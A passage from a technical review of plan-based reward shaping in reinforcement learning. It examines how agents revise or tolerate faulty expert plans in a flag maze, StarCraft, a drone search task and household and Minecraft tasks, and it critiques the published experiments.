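Counting episodes understates the amount of training, however, because early episodes with false flags could be extremely long. The scales on Efthymiadis's graphs of moves per episode go up to 45,000 for two false flags and 70,000 for three, compared with 2,500 for missing flags, in a maze of only 234 cells. The first few hundred episodes would therefore account for much more than 1% of the total moves.

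Some agents never found all the missing flags. According to Efthymiadis, this happened in "only 450 in a total of 50000 experiments". The figure can't be right as printed, since there were 30 runs per setting and 50,000 was the number of episodes in each run. If it refers to episodes, we can't use it to work out how many agents ended with an incomplete plan. It can't be a share of runs either, because 450 in 50,000 is 0.9%, while a single failed run out of 30 would be 3.3%. The method therefore sometimes leaves a model incomplete after 50,000 episodes, but we don't know how often.

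The agents without shaping performed worst, below even those that kept a faulty plan, but unshaped SARSA is a weak baseline in this maze.

It is harder to tell which part of the method produced the gain. The most informative missing comparison is with an agent that deletes low-confidence flags without searching for them. Efthymiadis suggests skipping the search in large environments and accepting that the agent will sometimes delete true facts, but does not test this. The searching agent is also the only one that can jump to earlier cells, but this probably didn't affect the result much because the agent learns no Q-values while it searches.

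### Results in StarCraft

Efthymiadis tested the method outside a grid world in StarCraft: Brood War, a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and produce armies. The agent had to learn an opening called the Battlecruiser rush, in which the player builds one resource-intensive warship as fast as possible and attacks before the opponent is ready.

The agent starts with one worker and a few basic buildings. Its state consists of the buildings it owns, its number of workers, and its stocks of minerals and gas in bands of 50 units. Two of its ten actions gather resources and the other eight build things. The only reward is 1,000 points for completing the Battlecruiser, which ends the game.

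The plan treated as correct has seven steps: Barracks, Factory, Science Facility, Physics Lab, Starport, Control Tower and Battlecruiser. It doesn't specify when to gather which resource or how many extra workers to build, so the agent must learn both. Building extra workers takes time at first but speeds up resource gathering later.

Efthymiadis estimated the reward an agent could earn without extra workers. The buildings and the warship cost 1,100 minerals and 750 gas, and one gathering action yields about 30 units, so the agent needs about 62 gathering actions, plus seven building actions. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1,000 after 69 actions is worth about 500. Agents with the correct plan earned between 550 and 600, and within 200 games they needed about 50 actions per game. Agents without shaping still needed about 200 actions at the end of training. Efthymiadis describes the shaped agents'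 policy as optimal but notes that the best number of workers is unknown, so the experiment shows only that these agents beat the estimate.

Each run of 500 games took 14 to 16 hours at the game's highest speed, so 30 repeats took about 450 hours for each agent in a comparison. Waiting for the unshaped agents to learn the task would have taken months.

To test incorrect knowledge, Efthymiadis added to the plan two to five units or buildings that the agent could not produce, such as Medics and Marines. In one of these plans, the Medic was the third of nine steps, so the agent could achieve only the first two. To test incomplete knowledge, Efthymiadis used a plan that lacked necessary buildings, such as the Barracks and the Starport. A third test combined up to eight false items with up to four missing ones.

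Agents that revised their plans ended close to the agents with the correct plan in all three tests, while agents that could not revise them spent most of their actions on irrelevant parts of the game. The repairs took a much larger share of training than in the maze:

| Task | Error | First revisions | Model correct | Share of training until correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag maze | False flags | Episode 50 | Episode 400 | 0.8% |
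| Flag maze | Missing flags | Episode 100 | Episode 600 | 1.2% |
| StarCraft | False units or buildings | Game 50 | Game 350 | 70% |
| StarCraft | Missing buildings | Game 30 | Game 200 | 40% |

Plan revision can evidently be useful even when it finishes late. An agent with false units in its plan played for about ten hours with at least one error in its model and still ended near the level of an agent with a correct plan. Each deletion probably helped by making a few more steps achievable.

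In the maze, missing items took longer to repair than false ones, but in StarCraft they took less time. This is probably because an agent can leave the maze without ever seeing flag B but can't build a Battlecruiser without the required buildings. The printed rule should repair a plan that omits the Barracks after the first completed game, because the agent owns a Barracks by then. Efthymiadis does not explain why the first revisions came only at around game 30. Unfinished games could explain some of the delay if the program stopped games after a maximum number of steps.

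The rule of adding whatever the agent finds also could not add a useless building to the plan here, because all six buildings the agent could construct were necessary for the Battlecruiser.

A larger gap is how the agent searches for false items in StarCraft. In the maze, the agent checks a flag by searching its room. A Medic has no room to search, and the agent has no action that would produce a Medic. Efthymiadis does not describe what the agent searched, or whether it could return to an earlier point in a game. The results are therefore good evidence that correcting a plan during learning helps in a second, quite different task, but they provide little information about how to check the plan there.

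### What the method takes for granted

Efthymiadis describes the search as the main obstacle to larger tasks. The amount of searching grows with the number of cells. The search also works only in simulations because the agent jumps back to earlier cells, whereas a robot would have to walk back, which may not be possible. Efthymiadis and colleagues suggest that a physical robot should instead use its sensors and look in places that its camera can't see directly.

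In *EMPIRIC* (2026), a recent work on robot planning, the agent checks its plan without jumps. It attaches an expected outcome to each skill and checks that outcome as soon as the skill has run. If it expects two glued blocks to rise together and they separate, the plan stops by default. The agent can then change the plan, gather more information, update its estimates or rewrite part of its simulator. As in the York experiments, every testing step counts towards the budget. The main difference is that a check after every step locates the error at once, whereas a confidence value accumulates over whole episodes and the agent must still search for the cause.

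The York method also needs a correct mapping from cells to rooms, both to decide where to search and to recognise what the agent has achieved. Suppose the coordinates for room C leave out its last two columns, and flag C lies in the outer one. The agent tries every action inside the coordinates, but the program pulls it back whenever it steps into the first missing column. Because the agent never reaches the flag, the program deletes a true fact from the model, even though the error is in the mapping.

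Correcting the plan also requires a vocabulary that already covers whatever is missing. The agent can add flag B to its model because its state has always recorded whether it holds flag B, but it could not add a lock on a door because the model has no term for one. Later researchers have relaxed part of this requirement. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes an agent that learns the preconditions and effects of its actions from noisy observations, but people still supply the predicates and the list of actions with their parameters. *Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (2025) goes further by having the agent discover missing operators, plan with them and receive reward for reaching the checkpoints of the new plan.

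Neither York procedure corrects a plan whose steps are in the wrong order. If the model contains exactly the right flags but the plan collects them along a long route, the agent finds every flag it expects and no others. Confidence therefore stays high, and the comparison at the end of the episode finds no discrepancy. Efthymiadis lists as a limitation that the agent may learn to complete every step and still take longer than necessary.

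Finally, the search relies on the maze behaving the same way every time. Efthymiadis and colleagues write that they do not assume deterministic moves, but later justify trying each action only once by saying the maze is deterministic. Efthymiadis simply assumes determinism for this method. Suppose a flag is present in four episodes out of five. If the agent searches during an episode when the flag is absent, the program deletes a fact that is true 80% of the time. An agent that also uses the procedure for missing flags could restore the fact after picking the flag up again, but its new plan no longer sends it to that room. A model in which a flag is either present or absent cannot record that the flag is usually there.

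## Experiments that revise a map of probabilities instead of a single plan

A probabilistic model can represent that a flag is usually present or that a door is usually open. In *Knowledge Revision for Reinforcement Learning with Abstract MDPs*, Efthymiadis and Kudenko (2015) replaced the single plan with such a model and corrected its probabilities while the agent learned. Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2014) had outlined the method in a two-page abstract with the same title. The agent no longer searches rooms for flags whose presence is in doubt or jumps back to earlier cells, because the program corrects the model from whatever the agent does.

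### A value for every abstract state

The approach goes back to Marthi's *Automatic shaping and decomposition of reward functions* (2007), which describes a program that learned a shaped reward from a given set of abstract states and abstract actions. The program first sampled the environment to find out what the abstract actions led to. The York researchers instead have an expert write down the possible transitions between abstract states. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) stacks several abstract models, each coarser than the one below it.

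In the 2015 version, each transition from an abstract state z to another, z′, has a probability Pr(z, z′). The program works out the values by repeating

V(z) ← max over z′ of Pr(z, z′)[R(z, z′) + γV(z′)]

until they settle, and the potential of a detailed state is the value of its abstract state, times an optional scaling factor. In the flag maze, every probability starts at 1, which amounts to full trust in the expert. The formula counts a failed transition as worth nothing. That suits a task in which failure ends the episode, but an agent that finds a door blocked is still standing in the room and can go another way.

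The imaginary door between rooms E and B shows how this differs from a plan. Suppose that completing the six-flag tour is worth 100 and the abstract model's discount factor is 0.9. For an agent holding flags C, E and F, the values are:

| Abstract state | Value in the correct model | Value with the false door |
|---|---|---|
| Room E | 34.9 | 43.0 |
| Room C | 38.7 | 38.7 |
| Hall B | 43.0 | 43.0 |
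| Room B | 47.8 | 47.8 |

The false door changes only one of these four values, the one for room E. The agent should gain about 3.5 points when it goes back into room C, but it loses 4.7 instead. It then gains 3.9 points in hall B and 4.3 in room B, as it would with a correct model. A single plan gives no reward for either of the first two moves of this detour.

### The revision rule

During an episode, the program keeps a list of the abstract transitions the agent makes. At the end, it does the following:

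1. It adds any transition that the model lacks, with probability 1.
2. It raises the probability of every transition on the list: Pr ← Pr + α(1 − Pr).
3. It lowers the probability of every other transition in the model: Pr ← Pr + α(0 − Pr).
4. It solves the model again and uses the new values as the potential in the next episode.

With a step size α of 0.1, the probability of a door that doesn't exist falls from 1 to 0.9 after one episode, to 0.81 after two and to about 0.12 after twenty. The false door stops affecting the value of room E much sooner, provided the agent makes the real detour in every episode. After three episodes, the route through the false door is worth 0.73 × 43.0, or about 31, which is less than the detour's 34.9.

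The agent does not have to go near the door for this to happen. That matters because the model lists each of the 64 sets of flags separately, with one entry for each direction through the door. One false door therefore has 128 entries, which all fall together.

The potential changes after every episode, and Efthymiadis and Kudenko rely on the 2012 theorem for dynamic potentials to show that this preserves the optimal policy. The limits of that theorem for revised plans apply here too. The changes never quite stop, because agents that make 30% of their moves at random take a slightly different route each time, so some probabilities keep rising and falling.

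### Untried doors and false doors

The rule has a serious weakness, which is that it lowers a transition the agent has not tried exactly as it lowers an impossible one. With a step size of 0.1, the probabilities develop like this:

| Episodes completed | False door | Real door, never used | Real door, used in every episode from the 21st |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
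| 20 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.89 |

The rule tracks roughly the share of recent episodes in which the agent made the transition, but planning requires the chance that the transition succeeds if the agent attempts it. The two are equal only when the agent attempts the transition in every episode.

On a long route, the error multiplies. From room B with flags C, E and F, the agent is still eight abstract moves from the end of the tour. If it makes none of those moves in the first ten episodes, each has a probability of 0.35, and the value of room B drops from 47.8 to about 0.01. A perfectly correct model would therefore lose most of its guidance towards the six-flag tour before an ordinary agent had managed to complete the tour once. (This is a deduction from the rule.)

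The published experiments show no such collapse, possibly because the revision used a smaller step. Efthymiadis and Kudenko list α = 0.1 among the agent's parameters and use the same letter in the revision rule, but Efthymiadis says only that α made little difference to the abstract-MDP agents and doesn't report the values tried. In an example in the thesis, the values of three states that include a nonexistent flag G fall from 111–140 to 20–34 over 1,000 episodes. With a step size of 0.1, they would be indistinguishable from zero by then. A step size of about 0.001 would fit the example much better, though the example's numbers may only be illustrative. At that rate, the probability of a false door would take about 2,000 episodes to fall to 0.12.

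Efthymiadis concedes that the agent could revise away a true belief, which cannot happen with the search-based method in a deterministic maze, but reports that it never happened in practice. After each experiment, Efthymiadis compared the final model with the correct one and found similar values, with some differences too small to hurt performance. This result is hard to reconcile with the rule if the comparison included states the agent rarely visited, because the values for their transitions should have ended up near zero.

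Oddly, the model can also recover faster when the expert omitted a door than when the expert included it. When an agent first uses a real door whose probability has fallen to 0.12, the probability rises to 0.21. If the expert had left the door out, it would have entered the model with a probability of 1. Lowering the probabilities only of transitions out of abstract states the agent visited during the episode could soften both problems. The model would then keep its original probabilities for regions the agent had not reached.

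### Results in the flag maze

Efthymiadis and Kudenko ran each setting 30 times for 50,000 episodes, using SARSA with eligibility traces and 30% random moves. They drew new errors for every run, an improvement on the 2008 experiments, where each error had a fixed place. For comparison, they also ran agents with a single plan, with and without the search-based revision.

| Errors in the model | Abstract MDP without revision | Abstract MDP with revision |
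|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 false flags | As good as with a correct model | As good as with a correct model |
| 1 to 3 missing flags | Worse than with a correct model | Close to a correct model |
| False, missing and misplaced flags, and wrong connections | Worse than with a correct model | Close to a correct model |

With false or missing flags, agents that revised a plan ended at about the same level as the abstract-MDP agents. The mixed test did not include the plan-revising agents, and it contained errors that their revision method handles poorly. Revising the abstract MDP helped most in this test, even though some of the randomly generated models may have contained no correct facts.

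Omitting a flag does harm because the abstract model then steers the agent away from it. In one of Efthymiadis's examples, the expert omits flag A, so room A looks like a detour on the way to flag D and has a value of only 85, compared with 96 for hall A. With a scaling factor of 1, the agent loses about 12 points when it enters the room. After the agent finds flag A and the program revises the model, room A has a value of 104 and entering it earns about 7 points.

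Repairing an omission takes more experience with an abstract MDP than with STRIPS. When the York program adds flag B to a STRIPS model, the planner can combine that fact with everything else in the model. An abstract MDP for five flags has 224 abstract states, and the sixth flag adds another 224. The revision rule adds only the transitions the agent has made, so if the agent first leaves the maze with flags B and D, the model still has no transitions for holding B together with C, E and F. The good results suggest that this matters less than one would expect from the number of added states, probably because the agent needs only the combinations along one good route.

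### Why false flags did so little harm

Efthymiadis explains the result for false flags with a small case. Flags A and D are real, and the model also contains a phantom flag G in room A. The plan goes from hall A to room A, takes flags A and G there, and continues to room D for flag D. The agent can complete only the first two steps. The next table follows the agent along the real route:

| Where the agent is | Plan step that sets the potential | Value in the abstract MDP |
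|---|---|---|
| Hall A | 0 | 30 |
| Room A | 1 | 34 |
| Room A, holding flag A | 2 | 38 |
| Hall A, holding flag A | 2, kept | 43 |
| Room D, holding flag A | 2, kept | 46 |
| Room D, holding flags A and D | 2, kept | 55 |

The plan's potential stops rising once the agent has flag A, while the abstract MDP's values rise all the way to flag D. The states that include flag G also have high values, but the agent never enters them, so they don't affect its rewards.

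This explanation is incomplete, because a phantom flag can also distort the values of states that the agent does enter. If the model's goal requires all three flags, an agent in room A with flag A is four abstract moves from the goal. Stepping into hall A would put it five moves away, so the value should fall, but in the printed example it rises from 38 to 43. Either the example uses a different reward, perhaps one also given for smaller collections of flags, or the figures are only rough.

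The layout of the maze may have helped too. Rooms A to E all contain at least one real flag, so a phantom flag in any of them attracts the agent to a room it has to visit anyway. In the single-flag maze, the phantom flag is in room C, which the agent otherwise has no need to visit. A model that requires every flag would keep increasing the agent's potential as it approached room C, even after it had picked up the real flag.

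Efthymiadis concludes that abstract-MDP agents do not need to revise incorrect knowledge, but the experiment does not support a conclusion that broad. In the test of incorrect knowledge, the only errors were extra flags. False connections appeared only in the mixed test, where revision did help. The earlier calculation for room E also shows that a false door changes the potential of a state the agent actually visits.

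False flags also add computing time, which learning curves do not show. Each flag doubles the number of abstract states, so six enlarge the model from 448 states to 28,672. Some of the thesis's abstract MDPs had more than 100,000 states and took over five minutes to solve, with a maximum of 17 minutes. At five minutes per solution, solving the model after each of 50,000 episodes would take about 174 days. A large task would need a program that starts from the previous solution or revises less often.

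### Drones searching a building

The second test came from QinetiQ, a British defence company that supported the research. A small drone has to find a villain in a building without being caught. The building is a grid, with rooms of 20 by 20 cells and corridors five cells wide. The drone earns 1,000 points for finding the villain and loses 50 for getting caught, and either event ends the episode.

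Each building has a route with a low risk of detection. Elsewhere, the probability of detection is 0.4 to 0.6 in rooms and 0.7 to 0.9 in corridors. Efthymiadis and Kudenko do not say whether these probabilities are per area or per move. Presumably they are per area, since at 0.4 per move a drone would cross a 20-cell room undetected only about once in 27,000 attempts.

The researchers added two to five random errors to the map of each of four buildings. The errors could involve rooms, corridors, connections, the villain's location or the probabilities themselves. In one example, the map lacks room 3, contains an imaginary corridor between rooms 5 and 6, and sets the risk of detection to zero in every corridor. It gives corridors D and E values of 85 and 81. In another example, where the model includes the danger, the corridors with those names have values of 4 and 8. The faulty map also assigns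 a value of 0 to rooms 1 and 2 and corridor A, so it gives no guidance there.

The results include the York group's clearest figures for how long an uncorrected error delays learning:

| Agent | Most buildings | Pharos Ascend (one of the four) | After 15,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty map, with revision | Quickly close to the agent with a correct map | Quickly close to the agent with a correct map | Same as the others |
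| Faulty map, without revision | Optimal policy after about 1,000 episodes | More than 4,000 episodes before it started to improve | Same as the others |
| No shaping | No good policy within 3,000 episodes | No good policy within 3,000 episodes | Same as the others |

The delay therefore differed at least fourfold between buildings, although the number of planted errors came from the same range. Efthymiadis and Kudenko do not say what made Pharos Ascend so hard. They also say they cut the graphs off at 3,000 episodes because performance did not change afterwards, which contradicts their account of the late improvement in Pharos Ascend and the eventual tie, both of which came after that point.

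They describe the tie at 15,000 episodes as what the theory suggests, but policy invariance does not determine when such a tie will occur. The agents also did not meet the usual conditions for convergence, because their learning rate and share of random moves stayed constant. The tie is an observation about these four buildings. It would come too late for a drone operator who could run only 3,000 training episodes.

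Random detection also makes the weakness of the revision rule worse. Suppose the drone tries a dangerous corridor in every second episode and gets through 20% of the time. That corridor's probability settles around 0.1. A completely safe corridor that the drone uses in one episode out of twenty settles around 0.05, so it looks half as promising in the model. Since the revised agents did well, either they explored enough to find the safe route early, after which the rule worked in its favour, or the probabilities changed slowly enough to give them time to find it.

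Efthymiadis and Kudenko did not include a single-plan agent in the drone test because its revision method would keep deleting and restoring the same facts as transitions succeeded and failed at random. That is a good reason to expect problems with revision, but the test doesn't show how a fixed plan along the safe route would have compared with the abstract MDP.

### The conflict with the 2008 result

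These findings are surprising after the 2008 experiments, in which SARSA with a correct abstract MDP did worse than SARSA with a single plan. Grześ and Kudenko attributed that result to the many rewarded routes distracting the agent, whereas Efthymiadis argues that having many routes protects it. A difference in mazes probably doesn't explain the conflict, since Efthymiadis used Grześ's original flag-maze code in some of the experiments.

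The abstract model's discount factor is a more likely explanation. Efthymiadis tested several values in the flag maze and found that 0.9 clearly beat 0.99, 0.8 and a fourth value, listed as 0.1 in the text but as 1 in the graph's legend. According to the thesis, this parameter can determine whether the shaping succeeds or fails. The York group's earlier work used 0.98.

The formula of Müller and colleagues for how long the reward for a plan step lasts shows why this might matter so much. When the only reward is at the goal, each abstract state is worth the next one times the abstract discount factor. With the task's own discount factor at 0.99, this gives:

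| Abstract discount factor | Value at the start of the six-flag tour, if the goal is worth 100 | Wasted moves that use up the gain from one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 85 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 72 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 21 |

With a discount factor of 0.98 in the abstract MDP, the agent uses up the gain from a step after about one wasted move, and a room takes many moves to cross. With a single plan and bare step numbers, the gain lasts for 68 moves after step 2 and about 5 at the end. At 0.9, the abstract MDP roughly matches the later part of the plan. Efthymiadis thinks 0.99 failed because the differences in potential were too large, but with one reward at the goal, a factor close to 1 makes neighbouring values more alike. At 0.8, the gain lasts even longer, but the values near the start are so small that they may have little influence. That would explain why an intermediate setting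 did best.

Grzes and Kudenko tried to make the comparison fair by choosing the abstract model's settings so that neighbouring values would differ by about one, like the steps of a plan. But the penalty for a wasted move depends on the level of the potential, and the levels were very different. The penalty is 1 point at a potential of 100, but 0.1 at step 10 of the plan.

By Wiewiora's equivalence, an agent with those abstract values behaves like an unshaped agent whose Q-values start between about 70 and 100, compared with 0 to 16 for an agent with the plan. High starting values make an agent try many alternatives before it settles, which would explain why the agent with the abstract MDP visited so many more abstract states in 2008 and why its early episodes were so long. In later York runs where all Q-values started at 600, agents with a correct abstract MDP ended only slightly below those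 with a plan.

The 2008 agents made fewer random moves as training went on, so an agent that had settled on the short trip to flag D became less likely to leave it. The 2015 agents kept exploring, used eligibility traces and trained for longer, so they had more opportunity to learn several competing routes properly.

Only the test of discount factors gives direct evidence for one of these explanations, because it changed one setting and left the rest alone. Separating the others would require running the 2008 agents with an abstract discount factor of 0.9, and the 2015 agents with falling exploration. Efthymiadis warns that 0.9 may suit only tasks with similar rewards and that other tasks could need fresh tuning. A designer who uses an abstract MDP to guard against errors in the model therefore has to find a good abstract discount factor by experiment, and could choose a bad one.

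## Experiments that tolerate a wrong plan without correcting it

The York agents need a way to find each fault in the model and time to repair it. Other researchers leave the model as it is and make the agent depend less on the parts that may be wrong. Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022) built such an agent, ASGRL, in *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity*. They reported that plan-based shaping failed on the tasks they used to test ASGRL. Müller and colleagues replied in 2023 that shaping handles wrong plans at least as well as ASGRL if the designer implements the potential correctly.

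ASGRL is a hierarchical agent. At the lower level, it learns skills, each of which is a policy for reaching one subgoal. At the upper level, a controller learns which skill to run next.

### What the model still has to get right

Guan and colleagues' main example is a household robot that must pick up a red key, recharge at a dock, open a red door and go to a destination behind it. A human expert describes the task in STRIPS but makes mistakes. The expert may think that any key opens the door, may not know about the battery, and may not realize that the door closes after the robot goes through.

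The method tolerates such mistakes as long as two conditions hold:

- The model's goal facts are true only in states that really are goal states.
- At least one real route to the goal makes the facts of at least one symbolic plan true, in the plan's order.

The second condition allows the model's other plans to be nonsense and the real route to involve things that the model leaves out. It also doesn't require any symbolic action to match something the robot can do.

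Guan and colleagues did not use the flag maze, but their conditions imply that the method would tolerate some errors there and not others. The imaginary door between rooms E and B would do no harm, because the agent enters room B after room E whether it uses a door or a detour. A nonexistent flag would break the second condition, because every plan includes holding it and the agent never can. So the method does not cover the clearest case of incorrect knowledge in the York experiments.

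### Landmarks

The agent doesn't know which of the model's plans is right, but anything they all share must be in the right one. Guan and colleagues therefore extract landmarks, which are facts that become true in every valid plan, and any ordering of them that holds in every plan. Apart from the goal, they keep only facts that are preconditions of some action. This removes "door ajar", which is a side effect of going through the door.

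In one household model, the expert knows about charging but not about the different keys. The landmarks place having a key before both opening the door and being charged, followed by being in the final room and then reaching the destination. The model allows the robot to open the door first and charge later, although the real robot would run out of power. Since the plans differ on this order, the landmarks don't specify it, and the agent tries both.

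In another version, the expert also forgets the lock and the battery. This leaves only two landmarks, the final room and the destination, so the agent has to learn everything else without help from the model.

### Several skills for each landmark

A landmark can be true in both useful and useless states. A robot that learns the fastest way to "has a key" picks up the nearest key, which is the wrong one. ASGRL therefore trains several skills for each landmark and rewards them for ending in different states. When skill i reaches a state s in which the landmark holds, it receives

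1 + α · log p(i | s)

and it receives nothing anywhere else. Here p(i | s) is the estimated probability that skill i was the one running, given that a skill ended in s. A skill that has an end state to itself gets the full reward of 1, because log 1 is zero. If two skills share an end state equally, the logarithm is −0.69 for both. The weight α is small enough to keep the total above zero, so reaching the landmark always beats failing to reach it.

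If α is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, sharing the nearest key is worth 0.65 to a skill, and having its own key is worth 1, discounted for the longer walk. The skill gains by switching if the extra walk is shorter than about 43 moves. Guan and colleagues' proof that skills do better by spreading out leaves out this discount, because it treats the reward for reaching a landmark as equal for all skills.

The controller uses Q-learning, and its state is the list of skills it has run so far. In each episode, it goes through the landmarks in one of the permitted orders and picks a skill for each. If a skill does not reach its landmark in time, the episode ends and the controller starts over. The controller gets a reward for the final goal and 1 point for each landmark it reaches. The landmark reward is not a difference between potentials, so the policy invariance guarantee does not cover it.

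### Plan-based shaping as a baseline

Guan and colleagues tested both household models, a crafting game and a platform game called Mario. In the crafting game, the agent has to build a ladder that takes several pieces of wood, but the model asks for only one. They ran each of these agents ten times:

- ASGRL
- a hierarchical agent that follows the symbolic plan
- a hierarchical agent with the same landmarks as ASGRL but only one skill for each
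- Q-learning with a potential equal to the number of landmarks satisfied so far
- Q-learning without any help

ASGRL solved all the tasks with high success rates, while the other agents failed. It also averaged a 90% success rate in a version of Mario where the state was an image. The single-skill agent has the same landmarks and controller as ASGRL, so its failure is good evidence that the variety of skills matters. Both simpler hierarchical agents succeeded every time with correct models, so the errors must have caused their failures. Guan and colleagues do not report how the shaping agent did with a correct model, so it may have failed for reasons unrelated to the errors.

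Two details of the set-up put the shaping agent at a disadvantage. First, Guan and colleagues multiplied its share of random moves by 0.995 after every episode, whether or not it had reached the goal, so the share fell from 100% to 5% in about 600 episodes. A skill in ASGRL became less random only when it reached its landmark, so it kept exploring for as long as it was failing.

The other is the size of the potential. In the household model with the battery, the agent has satisfied four landmarks just before it reaches the destination. If the goal is worth 1 point and terminal states have potential zero, the last move brings 1 − 4 = −3 points, so an agent whose other Q-values are near zero learns to rate completing the task below its other options. If terminal states keep their potential, policy invariance no longer holds. Guan and colleagues do not mention which rule they used.

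### The reply from the shaping side

Müller and colleagues limited the potential to the goal reward and set it to zero wherever an episode ends, including at the time limit. They compared this linear potential and their exponential one, which had a base of 32, against plain Q-learning and ASGRL with three skills per landmark. They ran each agent ten times on each task, for 500,000 steps per run, with γ = 0.99 and at most 2,000 steps per episode. After every five training episodes, they checked whether the agent could reach the goal while making 5% of its moves at random.

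The four tasks contain different errors:

- **Mario.** The agent needs two keys from the lower level to open a door on the upper one. The ladder breaks after one use, and a tube leads only downwards, so the agent must go down the tube and come back up the ladder. The expert doesn't know about the tube or about one of the keys, which is hidden in a box.
- **Household.** The robot has to unlock two doors with the matching keys and recharge before it reaches the goal. The plan has the right steps in the right order, but it accepts any key for either door.
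- **Over-planned Household.** The task is the same, but ten useless steps at the start of the plan lead the robot around the first room to a key that opens nothing.
- **Minecraft.** The agent must make a wooden pickaxe, a stone pickaxe and a pair of shears to harvest grass, and it dies if it enters a lava lake. The plan begins with collecting four pieces of wood, but the agent can carry only one.

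| Task | Plain Q-learning | ASGRL | Linear shaping | Exponential shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | Good | Usually slightly better | Usually slightly better | Usually slightly better |
| Household | Reliable in 4 of 10 runs | More reliable than Q-learning | Reliable by the end | Reliable, and faster than linear |
| Over-planned Household | Does not use the plan | Slightly slower than with the shorter plan | No success at any point | Best success rate |
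| Minecraft | No success | No success | One run succeeded, unreliably, at the end | All ten runs reliable after 150,000 steps |

In Mario, the plan's instruction to go down the ladder is harmful, but the potential need not reward it. An abstract state such as "at the bottom" doesn't specify how the agent got there, so the agent should get the same credit for taking the tube. This leaves the step ambiguous, like "has a key", and the agent learns from the task's own reward to arrive with the ladder intact.

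In Household, some unshaped agents reached the goal in test episodes at around 200,000 steps but later lost the ability. Müller and colleagues explain that these agents struggled to work out which of their many moves had earned the reward. Plan shaping helped with this even though it also gave credit for the wrong keys.

In Minecraft, the exponential agent skipped the early steps it could not achieve and learned to gather more wood when later steps required it. Minecraft violates ASGRL's second condition, so Guan and colleagues' theoretical guarantees do not apply there. The result still matters in practice because a designer who had made such a mistake in the plan would not know that the condition fails.

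### Why ten harmless steps ruined linear shaping

In the over-planned task, an agent can achieve all ten useless steps but doesn't need any of them. Linear shaping still went from solving the task reliably to never solving it. Müller and colleagues attribute this to how quickly the reward for each later step runs out. Early updates cause part of the problem, but the high potentials also make it harder to learn from a success.

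The optimal shaped value of a state is the discounted reward still to come minus the state's potential. If the goal is worth 1 point and lies d moves away, that is 0.99ᵈ − Φ(s). Suppose the useful part of the plan has six steps and the robot has just completed the first:

| Potential | Φ(s) at the first useful step | Distance within which the best move has a positive value |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, short plan | 0.17 | 178 moves |
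| Linear, ten extra steps at the start | 0.69 | 37 moves |
| Exponential with base 32, either plan | 0.00000003 | About 1,700 moves |

The robot still has two doors to pass and a battery to charge, which probably takes more than 37 moves. With the longer plan, the correct move would then have a negative value. If Q-values start at zero, every untried move looks better than the correct one, and the robot has to try them all before it settles on the right route. The exponential potential avoids this problem because it counts back from the end of the plan, so extra steps at the start leave the potentials of the useful steps unchanged. (These figures are a calculation from the formulas, not a result that Müller and colleagues report.)

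Their results with different bases fit this account as well as their own. In Household, no agent with a base of 1.01 or less ever solved the task, while every larger base gave a success rate between 0.8 and 1. The agents with a base of 1.01 could have failed because the reward for each step is negligible, or because the potential at the start of a six-step plan is already 0.94.

The over-planned task also provides the most direct evidence so far that, within a training budget, a wrong plan can be worse than no plan. Plain Q-learning ignores the plan, so its Household result should carry over to this task. Q-learning succeeded reliably in four of ten runs, while linear shaping succeeded in none. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 9% of the time.

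### Whether the potential was to blame in 2022

Müller and colleagues attribute the poor results of plan-based shaping in Guan and colleagues' earlier study to its potential function. Their own results suggest that the exploration schedule was at least partly responsible. Plain Q-learning, which uses no potential function, failed in Guan and colleagues' version of Mario but did well in Müller and colleagues' version. Müller and colleagues attribute this difference to their schedule, which, as in ASGRL, lowered the share of random moves only after successes.

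For the shaping agents, they changed both the schedule and the potential. They don't report running the old potential with the new schedule, or the reverse, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. The tasks also changed, and only Mario closely matches the original. The new Household has two locked doors instead of one, and the new Minecraft task requires a series of tools instead of a ladder. Even plain Q-learning does well in Mario, so results there show little about how much the potential matters.

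In the printed schedule, the share of random moves starts at 100% and falls only when the agent reaches the final goal. Taken literally, this means that an agent without skills moves at random until its first success, so the plan cannot guide its search before then. It needs 14 successes before fewer than half of its moves are random. To succeed for the first time in Minecraft, it would have to make two pickaxes and a pair of shears through random moves without ending in the lava. Perhaps successes in test episodes, where the agent follows its Q-values, also lowered the share, but Müller and colleagues do not specify this.

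All the agents also stored their successful episodes and learned from them repeatedly, which had much the same effect as DynaQ's simulated updates in the flag maze. This makes plain Q-learning a stronger baseline than the unshaped SARSA agents at York. It probably helped exponential shaping succeed too, but how much is unknown because no agent trained without it.

Both groups had an interest in the outcome, because Guan and colleagues were presenting ASGRL and Müller and colleagues were defending a technique that Kudenko had helped to invent. Müller and colleagues chose the base of 32 after trying several values on Household, which was also one of their test tasks. This is unlikely to have mattered much, because the larger bases all performed about equally well. The choice of tasks probably mattered more. ASGRL cannot work when the agent is unable to carry out the steps in the given order,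 whereas shaping can skip steps.

### Reaching the goal and reaching it well

Both studies measure how often the agent reaches the goal. An agent that gets there in 60 moves has a discounted return of 0.55, and one that takes 90 moves has a return of 0.40, but both count as successes. An agent that took 1,900 moves would also count as a success, even though its return would be almost zero. The results therefore don't show that any of the agents found the best policy.

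*Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning* (Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of agents that solved more problems but did not solve them efficiently. It trained PPO agents on nine sets of planning problems with no planted errors. Agents shaped by a potential based on a planner's estimate of the remaining distance solved 41.6% of the problems, compared with 40.4% for agents rewarded only on the final state. On a set of problems about planetary rovers, the figures were 60.7% and 56.4%, but the shaped agents' solutions were often much longer than those of an agent rewarded for achieving each subgoal. The potential is negative, so with a discount factor below 1 every idle move earns a small bonus, which may have lengthened the solutions. The experiments tested discount factors of 0.99 and 1.

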